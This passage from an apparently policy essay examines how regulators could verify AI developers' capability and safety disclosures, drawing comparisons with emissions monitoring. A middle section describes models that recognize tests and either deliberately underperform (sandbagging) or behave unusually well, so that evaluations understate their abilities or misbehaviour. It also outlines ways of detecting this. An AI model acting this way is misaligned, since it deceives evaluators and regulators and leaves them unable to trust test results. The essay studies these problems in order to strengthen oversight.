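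*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests remote monitoring with cryptographic techniques that don't reveal the content of a computation. That might give regulators a usable record even from a developer's own data centers. Showing what a computation was for in the record would be hard without giving up some of the secrecy.

### Outside tests and internal models

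Anyone with an account can test a released model, which makes independent measurement easier than measuring a landfill's emissions from an aircraft. For example, ARC Prize confirmed OpenAI's high score for GPT-6 Astra and also supplied the 62.7 percent figure that put that score in context.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to test from outside because the released model has safeguards. Suppose a university repeats the hacking test on the public version, and the model succeeds in only 3 percent of attempts because it refuses most of the others. That doesn't contradict the developer's 18 percent, which came from a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI also ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without production safeguards. An outside tester would need the version the developer tested, and the developer currently decides who gets it.

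The tester also needs to know that the model isn't changing. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes update a model in the middle of an evaluation, or switch to a weaker version when demand is high, without telling the evaluators. Researchers have begun building tools to detect such changes from the model's responses. Until those tools are reliable, a tester whose score differs from the developer's may not be able to tell whether the developer's figure was wrong or the model had changed.

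Outsiders can measure the plume from a leaking well, but they may have nothing to measure when a company uses an AI model only internally. A company may keep its most capable model for its own use, so independent measurement fails where it could matter most. The only practical substitute is an inspector inside the company.

Reports from users can supply some evidence after release. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a system for reporting harmful events, modeled on those in healthcare and transportation, that would collect data from developers and the businesses that use their models. If three companies reported that the model had broken into their networks, that would cast doubt on a claim that its safeguards prevent such attacks. But the reports couldn't confirm or refute the 18 percent, because nobody would know how many attempts had failed.

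### Models that behave differently under test

All these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. But a model may recognize a test and deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model can break into 36 percent of networks but recognizes half of the attempts as tests and fails those on purpose, it will score 18 percent. The log will be genuine and the arithmetic right, and an outside laboratory that repeats the test will probably get the same result.

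Brundage and colleagues expect both deceptive outputs and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) to become more likely as models grow more capable. Mowshowitz already lists sandbagging as a worry for users of GPT-6.2 Astra. A model can also recognize a test and behave unusually well, so a result such as Astra's 0 percent rate of exceeding its permission could be accurate for the test but understate how often this happens in real use.

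Air monitors that run on a published schedule have a similar weakness, since a plant can pollute more on days when they are off, but a manager who does this knows about the extra pollution. When a model sandbags, the developer may be as mistaken as everyone else, so neither an honest signature nor a large fine would help. Plants can likewise underreport without knowing it when the emission factor for their whole industry is too low.

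Researchers exposed the air monitoring problem by using satellite data from days when the monitors were off. The closest equivalent for AI is to compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its ordinary work. If it exceeds its permissions in 0 percent of tests but in 2 percent of similar real tasks, the tests are misleading. This comparison works better for unwanted behavior than for dangerous skills that are rarely used, because hardly any ordinary task requires breaking into a network. Testers can also make tests more like real work, or check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized a test, though outside evaluators have rarely had access to that reasoning.

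### Signatures and specific promises

A signature is easy to add to an AI report, but its value depends on what the signer has to certify. Suppose an executive asks the head of testing whether the 18 percent in the hacking report is correct. The head of testing says yes without mentioning the other runs, and the executive honestly certifies the figure. If the statement had to include the words "these are the results of every run," the executive would have to ask whether there were other runs, and the head of testing would have to disclose them or lie.

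Certification by a company's own staff is also vulnerable to pressure. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people, after the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96 percent of the parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 percent of employees perceived undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences for raising safety concerns. AI developers also work to tight release dates, so the people who run the tests would need protection if they reported an inconvenient result.

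Penalties work only if a regulator can prove that someone broke a rule. The hypothetical framework promises extra safeguards once a model reaches a 20 percent success rate on a particular test, so a prosecutor who obtained the other four results would have a strong case. If the framework had instead promised "appropriate safeguards for models with significant hacking abilities," the company could argue that 18, 23 or even 34 percent isn't significant. The prosecutor would have to find experts to disagree, and the company would find experts to support it. The EPA has the same difficulty with "reasonable estimates" in the Toxics Release Inventory.

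Brundage and colleagues say that companies have rarely made claims specific enough to verify, and laws that punish developers for breaking their own frameworks give them another reason to stay vague. Lawmakers could require every framework to contain a named test, a numerical limit and a deadline for acting when a model exceeds that limit. A regulator could then tell whether a company had kept its promise, although developers would have a reason to aim for results just under the limit, and a badly chosen limit could give false comfort.

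The penalty is also small for the companies it covers. California's law sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and even the smallest "large" developer takes in about $1.4 million a day. If releasing a model a month early brings in $20 million, a company could pay the maximum for one violation and still gain $19 million. For now, the embarrassment of a public finding is probably the stronger deterrent, though it too depends on a promise clear enough for the public to see that the company broke it.

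| Technique | What it needs | Fit for AI disclosures | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed methods | Agreed tests and a full statement of the setup | Good for stating methods, partial for prescribing tests | Tests age quickly, and weak setups hide dangerous abilities |
| Completeness and arithmetic checks | Standard fields and raw counts | Good | They can't detect runs that the developer leaves out |
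| Comparison over time | The same test and setup each time | Partial | Developers often change both |
| Outlier and digit tests | Many comparable figures | Poor | There are only about ten developers, with different tests |
| Site audits | Deep access, skilled staff and independent pay | Good | Few people are qualified, and developers control access |
| Log checks that discard the data | A standard log format, reliable grading and a register of runs | Promising but unproven | A developer can run a test without registering it |
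| Independent measurement | Access to the version the developer tested | Good for released models, poor for internal ones | Models may behave differently under test |
| Certification and penalties | Specific promises and fines that outweigh the gain | Partial | Frameworks are vague and maximum fines are small |
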